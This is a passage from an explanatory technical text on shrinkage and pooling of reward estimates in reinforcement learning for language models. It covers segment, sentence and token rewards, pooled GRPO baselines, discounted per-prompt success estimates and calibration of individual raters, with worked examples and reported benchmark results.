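or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The segment average and the token's own score are an example. With t² = 0.2, C is 0.28, F is 1 and X is 0.1, because a token's own score makes up a tenth of the average. The formula gives 0.18/1.08 = 0.17, the same weight as in the table. Overlap can also make mixing useless. If C = 1, F = 2 and X = 1, the best weight is zero, since the fine estimate contains all of the coarse one's error and adds more of its own. With X = 0, the same two estimates would have a best weight of 0.33 and a combined error of 0.67.

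The paper's experiments show that a compromise can also improve training. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent was trained on simulated household tasks with fixed mixtures of credit for the whole episode and credit for each step. Episode credit alone led to 85.94% success and step credit alone to 84.60%. All three mixtures did better than either alone, and equal weights did best at 93.05%. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so small differences mean little, but a gap of seven points is large. Step credit was calculated by comparing the outcomes of several attempts at the same task after the agent had faced the same observation. The mixture therefore combined two kinds of evidence, whereas ordinary shrinkage pulls one set of scores toward its own mean.

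### What pooling does to the update

More accurate rewards help only if they improve the update, and some updates don't change at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest form of update for language models, known as REINFORCE. It multiplies the gradient of the tokens' summed log-probabilities by the response's total reward minus a baseline. Suppose three segments have rewards of 3, 1 and −1. Shrinking them halfway toward their mean of 1 gives 2, 1 and 0. The total is 3 in both cases, so every token gets the same update.

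The usual form of PPO for human feedback also starts from one total reward. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the last token receives the whole reward for the response, while earlier tokens receive only a penalty for drifting from the original model. Advantage estimation then passes the reward back to the earlier tokens, and with λ = 1 it reaches each of them in full.

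Dividing the reward among sentences has an effect only if the algorithm treats the parts differently. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the response's reward into sentence shares that add up to 1, then uses them to scale the response's advantage up or down for each token. No share can be negative, so every sentence keeps the sign of the response's advantage. If a highly rated answer contains a bad sentence, the method may raise that sentence's probability only slightly, but it never lowers it.

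Shrinking segment rewards toward zero can change their total. Jia and colleagues start with raw segment values that add up to the outcome minus the estimated value at the start. They then shrink each value toward zero, so the new values may not add up to that difference. For example, halving rewards of 3, 1 and −1 would reduce their total from 3 to 1.5.

Pooling toward the response mean has a less obvious effect when each segment receives only the rewards from its own position onward. This is a standard way to reduce noise, since a segment can't affect what came before it. Let there be K segments with rewards r₁ to r_K, and let the trainer fix w in advance. After pooling, the rewards from segment k onward add up to

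w(r_k + … + r_K) + (1 − w) · (K − k + 1)/K · (r₁ + … + r_K)

The rewards from before segment k depend only on text that was already there, so their contribution to the segment's update averages zero. Its own and later rewards appear in both terms. Pooling therefore multiplies the expected update for segment k by

w + (1 − w)(K − k + 1)/K

The first segment keeps its full signal, and each later segment keeps a steadily smaller fraction. With ten segments and w = 0.5, the sixth segment keeps 0.75 of its signal and the last keeps 0.55. With complete pooling, the last segment keeps only 0.1. If the trainer estimates w from the same rewards, w depends on what the model wrote, so these fractions are only approximate.

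We can check this with two segments and complete pooling. Suppose the first segment has already earned 1, and the second is equally likely to be good, earning 1, or bad, earning 0. Without pooling, a good second segment has a multiplier of 1 and a bad one has 0, a difference of 1. With pooling, the multipliers are 1 and 0.5, so the difference is halved, and so is the expected signal to the second segment. The difference would still be 0.5 if the first segment had earned 3, because the multipliers would be 2 and 1.5.

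This loss of signal outweighs the reduction in noise. If the two rewards have independent noise with variance 1, pooling lowers the noise variance of the last segment's multiplier from 1 to 0.5. The standard deviation therefore falls to 71% of its original value, while the signal falls to 50%. The trainer could subtract the first reward's contribution as a baseline, since it depends only on earlier text, but that would leave half the second reward, which is no more informative than the full second reward.

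When the segment rewards are already advantages and each segment receives only its own, averaging in the neighbours' scores doesn't help to estimate any one advantage if the scoring errors are independent. This is because the true advantage of the next segment averages zero from any starting point, whatever the earlier advantages were, so successive true advantages are uncorrelated. The natural target for shrinkage is then zero, and shrinking every segment toward zero by the same factor only makes the update smaller. Quality scores are different, because a response with one clear sentence usually has others, and pooling can make them more accurate. But whatever we could have predicted about a sentence's quality from the text before it averages out of the update anyway. Shrinkage helps more when some segments' scores are noisier than others, since it can give the noisy ones less weight.

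How a reward enters the update also matters within a segment. Yin and colleagues divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. Without discounting of later rewards, the first token of a ten-token segment gets credit for the whole segment reward and the last token for only a tenth of it. They compared this even split with giving the reward once per segment and with repeating the full reward at every token. Answers averaged 2,257 characters with the even split, 2,666 with the reward given once, and 1,795 with the reward repeated. Repeating the reward multiplies a segment's total by its length. Yin and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to very negative rewards in long responses, which repetition amplifies. The even split did best on one benchmark that adjusts for length, but giving the reward once did best on another, so no method was clearly best.

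### Whether complete phrases are easier to score

The noise reduction in the error formulas comes from averaging the scores of separate tokens. Many segment scorers instead read the text up to the end of a segment and produce one score for it. If that score has noise variance u², the error per token is u² + (1 − 1/m)t², which is lower than the error of separate token scores only if it is less than s². For ten tokens with t² = 0.2 and s² = 1, u² must be below 0.82. Segments could therefore work simply because a left-to-right scorer is more accurate at the end of a phrase than in the middle, when it has not yet read the rest.

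*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for this. Its method generates a response one segment at a time, ending a segment when the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy, and tends to reject segments that lead to low scores. The paper also tests an ordinary reward model, trained to score complete responses, on partial responses from a human preference dataset. The scores for partial responses were closest to those for complete responses when the cuts followed this entropy rule. Cutting at full stops instead gave slightly better final answers (7.80 against 7.66 when GPT-4 graded them), but required 55% more calls to the language model.

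*TreeBoN* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with the same reward model and entropy threshold. It took many responses to one prompt, cut them about a third of the way through, and compared the partial scores with the final ones. The two were almost uncorrelated, and cutting at the end of an entropy-based segment raised the correlation only slightly. The scores also fluctuated from token to token, with no clearer pattern at segment ends.

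The prompts may explain the difference. Some prompts get high scores for almost any answer, and this alone makes partial and final scores correlate across a dataset. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the test in *TreeBoN* is more relevant to such training, although it used only one prompt, which is very little evidence.

Another example in *TreeBoN* shows that a natural break can still be a bad place to score a response. With a different reward model, the score of an explanation of variance fell by 6.13 after a line ending in "the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 two lines later. *TreeBoN* suggests that the response introduced the formula too abruptly. It seems at least as likely that the score fell because the reward model was trained on finished answers and this one stopped at a colon.

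Yin and colleagues found that the scorer's training matters too. When a whole-response scorer rewarded segments, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 14.39%, compared with 27.05% when the same kind of scorer rewarded whole responses. A scorer trained on segments did much better with the same segmentation rule, so ending each segment at a complete phrase is not enough by itself.

Where the borders fall can also matter when no scorer reads unfinished text. Jia and colleagues graded only the final answers of complete continuations, so incomplete phrases could not distort the scores. They compared four rules for choosing three branching points and trained a model on grade-school mathematics with five random seeds for each rule. Accuracy was 89.10% with fixed points, 89.25% with random punctuation breaks, 89.67% with the points of highest entropy, and 90.31% with the punctuation breaks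 of highest entropy. Better borders can evidently help in other ways, perhaps by giving the model more varied continuations to learn from, so a gain from them does not prove that the scorer is more accurate on complete phrases.

An experiment could separate this explanation from noise reduction by changing one thing at a time and checking whether segment rewards keep their advantage over token rewards:

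| Change | If segments help by averaging noise | If segments help because phrases are complete |
|---|---|---|
| Score each segment a few tokens before its phrase ends, but reward the same tokens | Advantage remains | Advantage shrinks |
| Average many independent scores at every position | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains |
| Let the scorer read the whole response before it scores any part | Advantage remains | Advantage shrinks |

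Moving the scoring point alone is better than moving the borders, because a border in the middle of a phrase would also put less similar tokens into the same segment. That would raise t² and make averaging less effective. Each condition needs a scorer trained for it, or the result may only reflect the scorer's unfamiliarity with the input.

Before any training, the experimenters could check the scorers' accuracy by correlating partial scores with final ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) did this for blocks of fixed size on 50 prompts. Here, the experimenters should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt. Averaging repeated scores helps only if the scores vary. An ordinary reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the repeats would have to come from a judge model that samples its answers or from several reward models trained on different data.

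## Shrinkage across prompts and across raters

Classical shrinkage fits some other estimates in reward training better than it fits segment rewards. The closest match is the baseline in GRPO and similar methods, which is an estimate of the model's average reward on each prompt, because a batch typically has dozens of prompts with only a few responses to each.

### Pooling the baselines of a batch

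Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, shrink each prompt's mean reward toward the mean of the batch. With n prompts and m responses to each, their baseline for one response is

b = w · (mean reward of the other responses to its prompt) + (1 − w) · (mean reward over the other prompts)

Let σ² be the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and τ² the variance of the true mean rewards between prompts. The mean of the other m − 1 responses has noise variance v = σ²/(m − 1). The baseline's mean squared error is lowest when the weight on the batch mean is

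1 − w = (n − 1)/n · v/(τ² + v)

This is the weight from the two-level normal model with a small correction for estimating the batch mean, and it also holds for rewards that are always 0 or 1.

Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with 4 responses each, σ² is 0.15 and τ² is 0.10. Then v is 0.05, and the weight on the batch mean is 63/64 × 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. The baseline's mean squared error is 0.050 if it uses only the prompt's own responses, 0.102 if it uses only the other prompts, and 0.034 with the best mixture of the two.

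The published code pools less than the formula would. It estimates τ² from the variance of the observed prompt means, which includes their noise, so in this example it would give the batch mean a weight of only about 0.21. That still achieves nearly nine-tenths of the possible reduction in error. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the same kind of estimate, because subtracting the noise variance can leave a negative number. Its method is similar but shrinks toward a running average over all of training.

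Total squared error is also the right loss for this problem. A response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, so the average squared advantage is σ² plus the baseline's mean squared error. In the example, pooling lowers the average squared advantage by 8%, from 0.200 to 0.184. If pooling makes the baseline worse for one unusual prompt, the only harm is some extra variance, which smaller errors on the other prompts can offset.

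### Why the bias does no harm

The pooled baseline is too high for most hard prompts and too low for most easy ones, but the expected update is still exactly right, as with any baseline that does not depend on the response. For a response y, the baseline subtracts b ∇ log π(y) from the update, and the average of this term over all possible responses is

b Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

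because the probabilities of the responses always sum to 1. Even a baseline of 50 would leave the expected update unchanged, although the variance would be enormous.

To keep b independent of y, Zeng and colleagues exclude the response being scored from the prompt mean, and exclude that response's whole prompt from the batch mean. They also estimate the weight from the other prompts only. If the weight were fixed, including the response's own reward in the means would only rescale the update. But a weight estimated from that reward would change with the response, which could bias the update's direction.

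Suppose one of four responses to a prompt is correct and the other prompts average 0.5. With a third of the weight on the batch mean, the correct response has a baseline of about 0.17 and an advantage of 0.83. Each wrong response has a baseline of 0.39 and an advantage of −0.39. Without pooling, the advantages would be 1 and −0.33.

If all four responses are wrong, the unpooled advantages are all zero, while pooling gives each response an advantage of about −0.17. Han and colleagues present this as extra training signal from prompts that GRPO would waste. But if the model has no chance of solving the prompt, the resulting updates average out to zero and only add noise. If it sometimes succeeds, an unpooled leave-one-out baseline gives the same expected update through the groups that contain a correct response. Pooling therefore helps only by lowering variance across the batch, and adds no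 information about which responses are better.

### Measured gains

Zeng and colleagues compared their baseline with the unpooled leave-one-out mean. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,900 mathematics problems, using 64 prompts per batch and 4 responses per prompt. Their baseline raised accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms. With rewards from a model of human preferences, it also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rates on three chat benchmarks from 55.3% to 56.7%, from 5.6% to 7.4%, and from 20.2% to 23.4%.

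A smaller experiment varied the number of responses per prompt while training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The table gives the final accuracy averaged over five random seeds.

| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other responses to the prompt | 54.49% | 56.34% | 58.31% |
| Other prompts in the batch | 54.19% | 56.06% | 57.22% |
| Shrinkage mixture | 55.22% | 57.33% | 58.93% |

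The mixture did best each time, but it beat the unpooled mean by a point or less. With eight responses, one of its seeds reached 60.12% and another 57.89%, so the 0.6-point lead in that column is weak evidence on its own.

In four experiments, the measured variance of the gradient during training was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with the shrinkage baseline than with the unpooled one. These figures compare separately trained models, so they may partly reflect differences in what the models had learned. A more controlled test applied each baseline to the same stored responses and measured the squared distance between the resulting gradient and a precise estimate of the true gradient. Shrinkage reduced this squared distance by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7% with 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt. The 8.6% reduction with 4 responses is close to the 8% in our four-response example.

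Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the prompts need to be alike. They mixed logic puzzles with arithmetic puzzles that the model solved about equally often. A weight of about 0.4 on the batch mean gave the lowest gradient variance for each kind of puzzle and for the mixture. It reduced variance by 5.3% for the mixture, compared with 14.7% and 11.8% for the separate sets. Prompts with similar success rates can therefore be exchangeable enough for pooling, even if their content differs.

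### A prompt's own history

A prompt's estimated success rate can also be shrunk toward its past results. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep running counts of successes and failures for each prompt, both starting at 1. When the prompt comes up in the next pass through the data, they multiply the old counts by a discount factor between 0 and 1 and add the new results. The estimated chance of success is the success count divided by the total. This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability.

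Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the model gets 2 of 8 responses right in the first pass and 4 of 8 in the second. The success and failure counts are 2.5 and 6.5 after the first pass, for an estimate of 0.28, and 5.25 and 7.25 after the second, for an estimate of 0.42. The old estimate gets 36% of the weight in the new one, which cuts the variance to 41% of that of the second pass's raw average but adds a bias equal to 36% of the difference between the old estimate and the current chance of success. If the current chance is 0.5, pooling lowers the mean squared error unless the old estimate was off by more than about 0.38.

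Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and four passes through the data:

| Average accuracy | GRPO | With discounted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 26.55% | 29.98% |
| 8B, six mathematics benchmarks | 48.99% | 51.31% |
| 1.7B, three general reasoning benchmarks | 22.74% | 32.79% |
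| 8B, three general reasoning benchmarks | 51.54% | 59.88% |

They chose each model's discount factor by comparing results on the mathematics benchmarks, so those gains are probably somewhat inflated. Their significance tests cover repeated evaluations of the trained models, not repeated training runs. The best factor was 0.5 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one, whose success rates changed less after early training. With no discounting, the smaller model scored 26.29%, slightly below plain GRPO.

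To measure the estimation error directly, they sampled 128 extra responses for each of a tenth of the training prompts. The discounted estimate had a mean squared error of 0.0083 at its best factor, 0.4. An exponential moving average of the prompt's success rates had an error of 0.0086, and smoothing the current results toward one half gave 0.0108. They also tried the classical empirical-Bayes method, with a prior fitted across all prompts. It needed no discount factor and had a lower error than the raw average, but a higher error than the discounted estimate at its best factor. A prompt's own recent history was apparently a better shrinkage target than the average of other prompts, although the discounted estimate had an advantage because its factor was chosen on the same data.

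This method includes the response it is scoring in its estimate. In the example, each response contributes 1 of the 12.5 total counts, so if the trainer only subtracts the estimate, the expected update shrinks by 8% and keeps its direction. The main version also divides by an estimated standard deviation, which weights prompts differently depending on their difficulty and so changes the training objective. A version without that division still raised the smaller model's average mathematics score from 27.98% to 29.94%.

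### Global, category and task means

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSteer*, pool at several levels. They train a language model to assemble and repair a team of agents, and they need to know how often a fixed reference version of that model succeeds at each task. The estimate for a category of tasks is

(successes in the category + 2 × global mean) / (runs in the category + 2)

The estimate for a task has the same form, with the category mean as the target and 0.5 in place of 2. If a task has a recorded success rate, they first combine that rate with the category mean, giving the mean the weight of four runs.

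Suppose the global mean is 0.5 and the model has succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in a category. The category estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. If one of a task's three other runs succeeded, the task estimate is (1 + 0.5 × 0.58)/3.5, or 0.37. The task's own runs get 86% of the weight, so there is little pooling.

Light pooling seems sensible here, because the task estimates predicted the outcomes of reference runs much better than the category means did. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.812 for the task estimates and 0.506 for the category means, where 0.5 is guessing. Replacing the measured estimates with a freely learned number lowered scores by an average of 6.59 points across six benchmarks, but this test doesn't isolate the benefit of pooling because it removed the measurements altogether.

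At the task level, each run's estimate excludes that run's own outcome, so two runs of the same task can get very different estimates. If a task has one success and one failure, and the target is 0.5, the successful run gets an estimate of 1/6 and the failed run gets 5/6. An ordinary policy-gradient baseline can differ between runs like this without biasing the update. But EvoSteer uses the estimate inside a regression that assigns values to intermediate states, and its theoretical guarantee requires runs that pass through the same state to share one value. The usual argument that a biased baseline is harmless therefore doesn't cover this use.

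### Pooling across raters

Human raters use scoring scales differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models each rater's score as a slope times the reward model's score, plus an offset and noise. It fits a line for each rater, then shrinks the slope and offset separately toward the population averages. Each shrinkage weight has the usual form, with the sampling variance of that rater's slope or offset as the noise, so the estimates for raters with few ratings move the most toward the averages.

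Raj tested this on 1,394 raters who scored responses from 0 to 100. The root mean squared error in predicting held-out scores was 27.13 points without calibration, 25.52 with one calibration line for all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Most of the 8.58% improvement over the common line came from allowing raters to differ, and shrinkage added the rest. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, the improvement over the common line was 9.66%.

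Shrinkage beat the common line once a rater had at least five ratings, while separate lines needed 20 ratings to do so. With about three ratings, shrinkage was worse than the common line. Overall, it helped 71.9% of raters and hurt the other 28.1%. Results on another dataset depended heavily on the reward model. One model's error fell by 42%, but Raj reports negative gains for two others, of −171% and −110%.

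Better calibration may not change training. A rater's line almost always slopes upward, so it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. If one rater's line applies to every response to a prompt, GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the group mean and the slope when it divides by the standard deviation. Shrinking the offsets alone gave a 7.46% improvement in Raj's test, so most of the gain would disappear under GRPO. Calibration matters more when training compares scores from different raters or balances the reward against a penalty of fixed size.

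### When the pooled number is the reward

Unlike bias in the baseline, bias in the rewards can change which sentence the model learns to write. Suppose the common mean is 1 and a scorer is much noisier on technical sentences than on plain ones. The trainer therefore uses a shrinkage weight of 0.3 for technical sentences and 0.9 for plain ones. A technical sentence with a true value of 3 then gets an average reward of 1.6, while a plain sentence with a true value of 2 gets 1.9. Training favours the worse sentence, and collecting more data with the same weights doesn't correct this. The weights may still minimize total squared error across all the sentences.

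A segment's advantage is the expected final reward at its end minus the expected final reward at its start. The start value is a baseline, so shrinking its estimate does not bias the segment's expected update, provided the estimate doesn't depend on what the model wrote in that segment. The end value acts as the reward, so shrinking its estimate can bias the update. Since each segment starts where the previous one ends, a trainer could keep two estimates at each border, an unpooled one to reward the segment before it and a pooled one as the baseline for the segment after it.

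## Segment rewards learned from whole-response preferences

A segment scorer trained on comparisons of whole responses also pools reward across segments, but its pooling weight is not set deliberately, unlike those of the methods in the previous section. Most preference data records only which of two complete responses a person preferred. Yin and colleagues use such data to train a model that scores short segments, and then use its scores as rewards in PPO.

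### From one comparison to many scores

The method first cuts each response into segments, which average about ten tokens. A token starts a new segment if a language model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning predicts it with an entropy above 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the uncertainty of a choice between about six equally likely tokens. The idea is that the start of a phrase is hard to predict, while the rest usually follows from it.

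The reward model then reads the prompt and the response up to the end of a segment and gives that segment a score r. A response with T segments is worth the average of its scores:

e = (r₁ + … + r_T) / T

The predicted chance that a person prefers the first of two responses depends on the difference between their averages:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e₁ − e₂)))

If the first response has segment scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the second has 1 and −1, their averages are 1 and 0, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at examples in their dataset, and they note that other datasets may need a different rule.

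Before PPO uses the scores, the trainer has to put them on a standard scale. Openings such as greetings tend to score low, so subtracting one overall mean would give them very negative rewards. Yin and colleagues worry that this would produce an impolite model. They therefore use the preference data to fit the mean and standard deviation of the scores as functions of a segment's relative position in the response. They subtract the predicted mean for that position and divide by the predicted standard deviation, then split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

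### What the labels leave open

A preference label constrains only the difference between the two responses' average segment scores. Scores of (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 4) all average 1, so they predict the same choice. Fixing the average of a response's T segment scores still leaves T − 1 of them free to take any value.

Because the average weights all segments equally, a label pushes every score in the preferred response up by the same amount, including the weakest sentence's, and every score in the rejected response down by the same amount. In the example, the model gave the observed choice a probability of 73%. The remaining 27% determines the size of the push, which is 0.09 for each of the three preferred segments and −0.13 for each of the two rejected ones.

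A single label is therefore completely pooled across the segments of a response. Segments in the same response get different scores only because similar segments occur in other comparisons. If a kind of phrase appears in 60 preferred responses and 40 rejected ones, training pushes its score up more often than down. How far the scores separate depends on which segments the network represents similarly, how much data there is and how long training lasts. The procedure doesn't estimate the noise variance or the between-segment variance, so there is no reason to expect it to pool by the best amount.

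Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the same problem in simulated robots. Many reward functions fit a small set of comparisons, and the learner chooses between them arbitrarily, so it may reward unfamiliar behaviour wrongly. To favour some reward functions over others, they train a second model to predict what happens next and treat the moments it relies on most as important. A penalty then pulls each moment's reward toward a share of the predicted total proportional to its importance. This recovered 20% more reward on one set of robot tasks and 15% more on another. The measure of importance is an explicit guess that other researchers can test.

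Two scorers can divide reward differently among the segments of a response and still produce the same average update. This happens when they agree on the total reward of every response the model could write, and each token gets full credit for the rewards of its own segment and all later ones. That credit equals the total minus the rewards of earlier segments, which depend only on text already written. Switching scorers therefore changes only a baseline, which affects the noise in the update but not its average.

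In practice these conditions rarely hold. Two scorers that fit the same finite dataset will usually give new responses different totals. Dividing by a standard deviation that varies with position also changes the totals. An even split gives a segment's later tokens less credit, as explained earlier.

The labels also don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 1 to every segment's score doesn't change the difference between two averages. But PPO maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, so the same change adds 20 to the total for a 20-segment response and only 10 to the total for a 10-segment response. Normalization fixes the level by giving a typical segment in the preference data a reward of about zero. A model that writes better segments than these can still get more reward by writing more of them. If each segment is worth 0.5, ten segments add up to 5 and twenty add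 up to 10, although the averages are equal.

### Results on three language models

Yin and colleagues first trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers its answers to a reference model's. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and also gives a win rate adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations.

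| Reward unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89% | 14.41% | 25.1% | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Sequence | 27.05% | 29.07% | 31.3% | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 32.8% | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 34.0% | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 27.2% | 7.58 | 1,940 |

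Segment-level rewards did best on all four quality measures. They beat sequence-level rewards by 4.0 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 2.7 points on Arena-Hard. These gaps are not large compared with the noise. The limited number of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 points, and differences between training runs would add to that.

The replications are more convincing. They used an earlier training stage of Phi3.1-mini and a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, and the order was the same both times:

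| Model and benchmark | Sequence | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini, length-controlled AlpacaEval | 19.39% | 22.48% | 26.19% |
| Phi3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | 19.5% | 23.2% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled AlpacaEval | 21.20% | 23.84% | 25.11% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.7% | 26.0% | 30.4% |

Here even token-level rewards beat sequence-level rewards, so much of the gain may come from having rewards throughout the response. Neither replication included sentences.

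Yin and colleagues conclude that sentence rewards do not generally improve on sequence rewards, but on Phi3-mini sentence rewards scored higher on every quality measure except length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the long answers they produced lowered the score. The rule for splitting text into sentences also cut at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks, so many "sentences" were clauses or fragments and may not have been much longer than the ten-token segments.

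### Scores for unfinished text

When a scorer trained on whole responses was used to reward individual segments, the model scored 14.39% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 11.1% on Arena-Hard, both lower than before training. Its average answer shrank to 691 characters. A plausible reason is that the scorer had learned to give low scores to text that stops early, so each extra segment lowered the model's reward.

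*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows how unreliable a standard reward model's scores are partway through a response. Standard training uses only the score at the last token, so the earlier scores are untrained. Across seven base models, standard reward models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when they read both responses in full, but 48% to 60% of the time when they read only the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%.

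The drop in accuracy on half-responses is only partly due to their containing less information. Nikulkov adds two penalties during training, one for partial scores that differ from the final score and one for large jumps between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy on half-responses rose to as much as 88.9%, with almost no loss on complete ones. The first penalty is smallest when each partial score equals the average final score of responses that begin the same way. The change in score across a segment then estimates the segment's advantage, which is a principled reason to divide the reward this way rather than another.

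The penalty's weight still has to be chosen well. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with only the first penalty, a weight of 0.01 raised half-response accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% and left accuracy on complete responses unchanged at about 93%. A weight of 1 cut accuracy on complete responses to 72.8%. Nikulkov suggests summing the token-level changes over sentences or steps to reduce noise, but the experiments used the scorer as PPO's critic instead, so they didn't test whether more accurate partial scores lead to better segment rewards. Using the scorer as the critic saved memory and time but didn't make the trained model better.

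Yin and colleagues also tried the opposite mismatch, using their segment scorer to give one reward per response. This produced 27.15% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with a whole-response scorer. The segment scorer was apparently no better at judging complete answers, and the gain appeared only when PPO received the rewards segment by segment.

### Normalization and splitting

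Two choices that have little to do with segments as such had effects as large as the choice of unit. The first row below is the full method on Phi3-mini, and each other row changes one thing:

| Change to the method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| No normalization | 19.64% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
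| Mean and standard deviation of final segments only | 20.30% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
| Segment reward given once, not split | 25.98% | 39.1% | 2,666 |
| Full segment reward repeated at every token | 26.34% | 23.0% | 1,795 |

All five alternatives score lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval than sequence-level rewards, which score 27.05%. Segment-level rewards therefore beat sequence-level rewards on that benchmark only with the right normalization and split.

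Greetings don't fully explain why position matters so much. If the model drops its greeting, the next segment becomes the opening, and the low opening mean is subtracted from that segment's score instead. Over a whole response, the position-specific means add up to roughly the same total as the overall mean applied to every segment, so both methods subtract about the same amount for an extra segment. Most of the 14-point gap probably has another cause. Dividing by different standard deviations changes how much each part of a response counts, and rewards centred at every position may be easier for PPO's critic to predict early in training.

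Repeating the reward amplifies the penalties for very negative segments, which fits the short answers in the last row. Yin and colleagues also suggest that giving the reward once, with zeros at the other positions, dilutes these penalties and so makes answers too long.

Dilution is harder to justify than amplification. A segment's total reward is the same whether the trainer gives it once or splits it evenly. If the trainer gives a penalty once, at the end of a ten-token segment, and doesn't discount later rewards, every token is assigned the whole penalty. With an even split, each token is assigned only 55% of it on average, so splitting should weaken the penalty. The difference in length may instead come from the critic or from how PPO passes rewards back.

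### Rewards for complete sentences

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a trained segmenter to find sentence boundaries, which avoids mistaking a decimal point for a full stop. They define a sentence's reward as the scorer's output after the sentence minus its output before it. If the outputs are 0 after the prompt and 2, 1 and 3 after three successive sentences, the sentence rewards are 2, −1 and 2.

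With equal weights, these rewards add up to 3, the last output minus the first. The outputs in between cancel, so whole-response labels never train them, and the model is an ordinary whole-response scorer. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning a weight for each sentence. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the response's score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4

We can also write this in terms of the outputs as 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3. Each intermediate output is multiplied by the drop in weight from one sentence to the next. If people prefer this response, training raises the output after the first sentence. It lowers the output after the second, but only because the third sentence has a larger weight than the second. The learned weights therefore determine how the scorer distributes credit here, although the label contains no information about individual sentences.

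The sentence scorer was 2.7% more accurate than a whole-response scorer on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of reward and compared the answers on AlpacaEval. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model trained on sentence rewards:

| Compared with a model trained on | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
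|---|---|---|
| Whole-response rewards | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| A whole-response scorer applied to sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| The sentence scorer, with one reward per response | 55.8% | 53.4% |

Applying a whole-response scorer to unfinished text did badly here too. But after the length adjustment, the lead of segment rewards over whole-response rewards is too small to mean much, particularly because all the training runs used the same random seed.

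The results also depend on small details of the scorer, such as whether a special marker follows each sentence. One variant, much like the method of Yin and colleagues, used the scorer's output after each sentence as that sentence's reward and averaged these rewards. It did worse than whole-response rewards when the marker was present. Without the marker, it beat whole-response rewards in 57.6% of raw comparisons, compared with 54.9% for the version with score differences and learned weights. The length-controlled figures were 49.8% and 52.2%, respectively, so neither version was clearly better.

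*S2T-RLHF* states that a whole-response reward doesn't determine how much each sentence contributed, and it looks for further evidence instead of relying on the network to generalize. It replaces a sentence with several alternatives and measures how the score of the whole response changes, so the scorer always receives a complete response. These changes show how sensitive the scorer is to each sentence, and the method uses them to set each sentence's share of the reward. However, they measure only the scorer's sensitivity, so if the scorer ignores a false claim, replacing that claim will have little effect on the score.

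The experiments used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Early in training, sentence shares alone gave higher rewards and less drift from the original model than token weighting alone, but token weighting ended with the higher reward. Token weighting was also more likely to become unstable early on at high learning rates. The full method, which combines the two, beat both. Its lead was 19 points over sentence shares alone and 7 points over token weighting alone with one judge model, and 5 and 9 points with another. Token-level detail therefore seems useful once training is stable.

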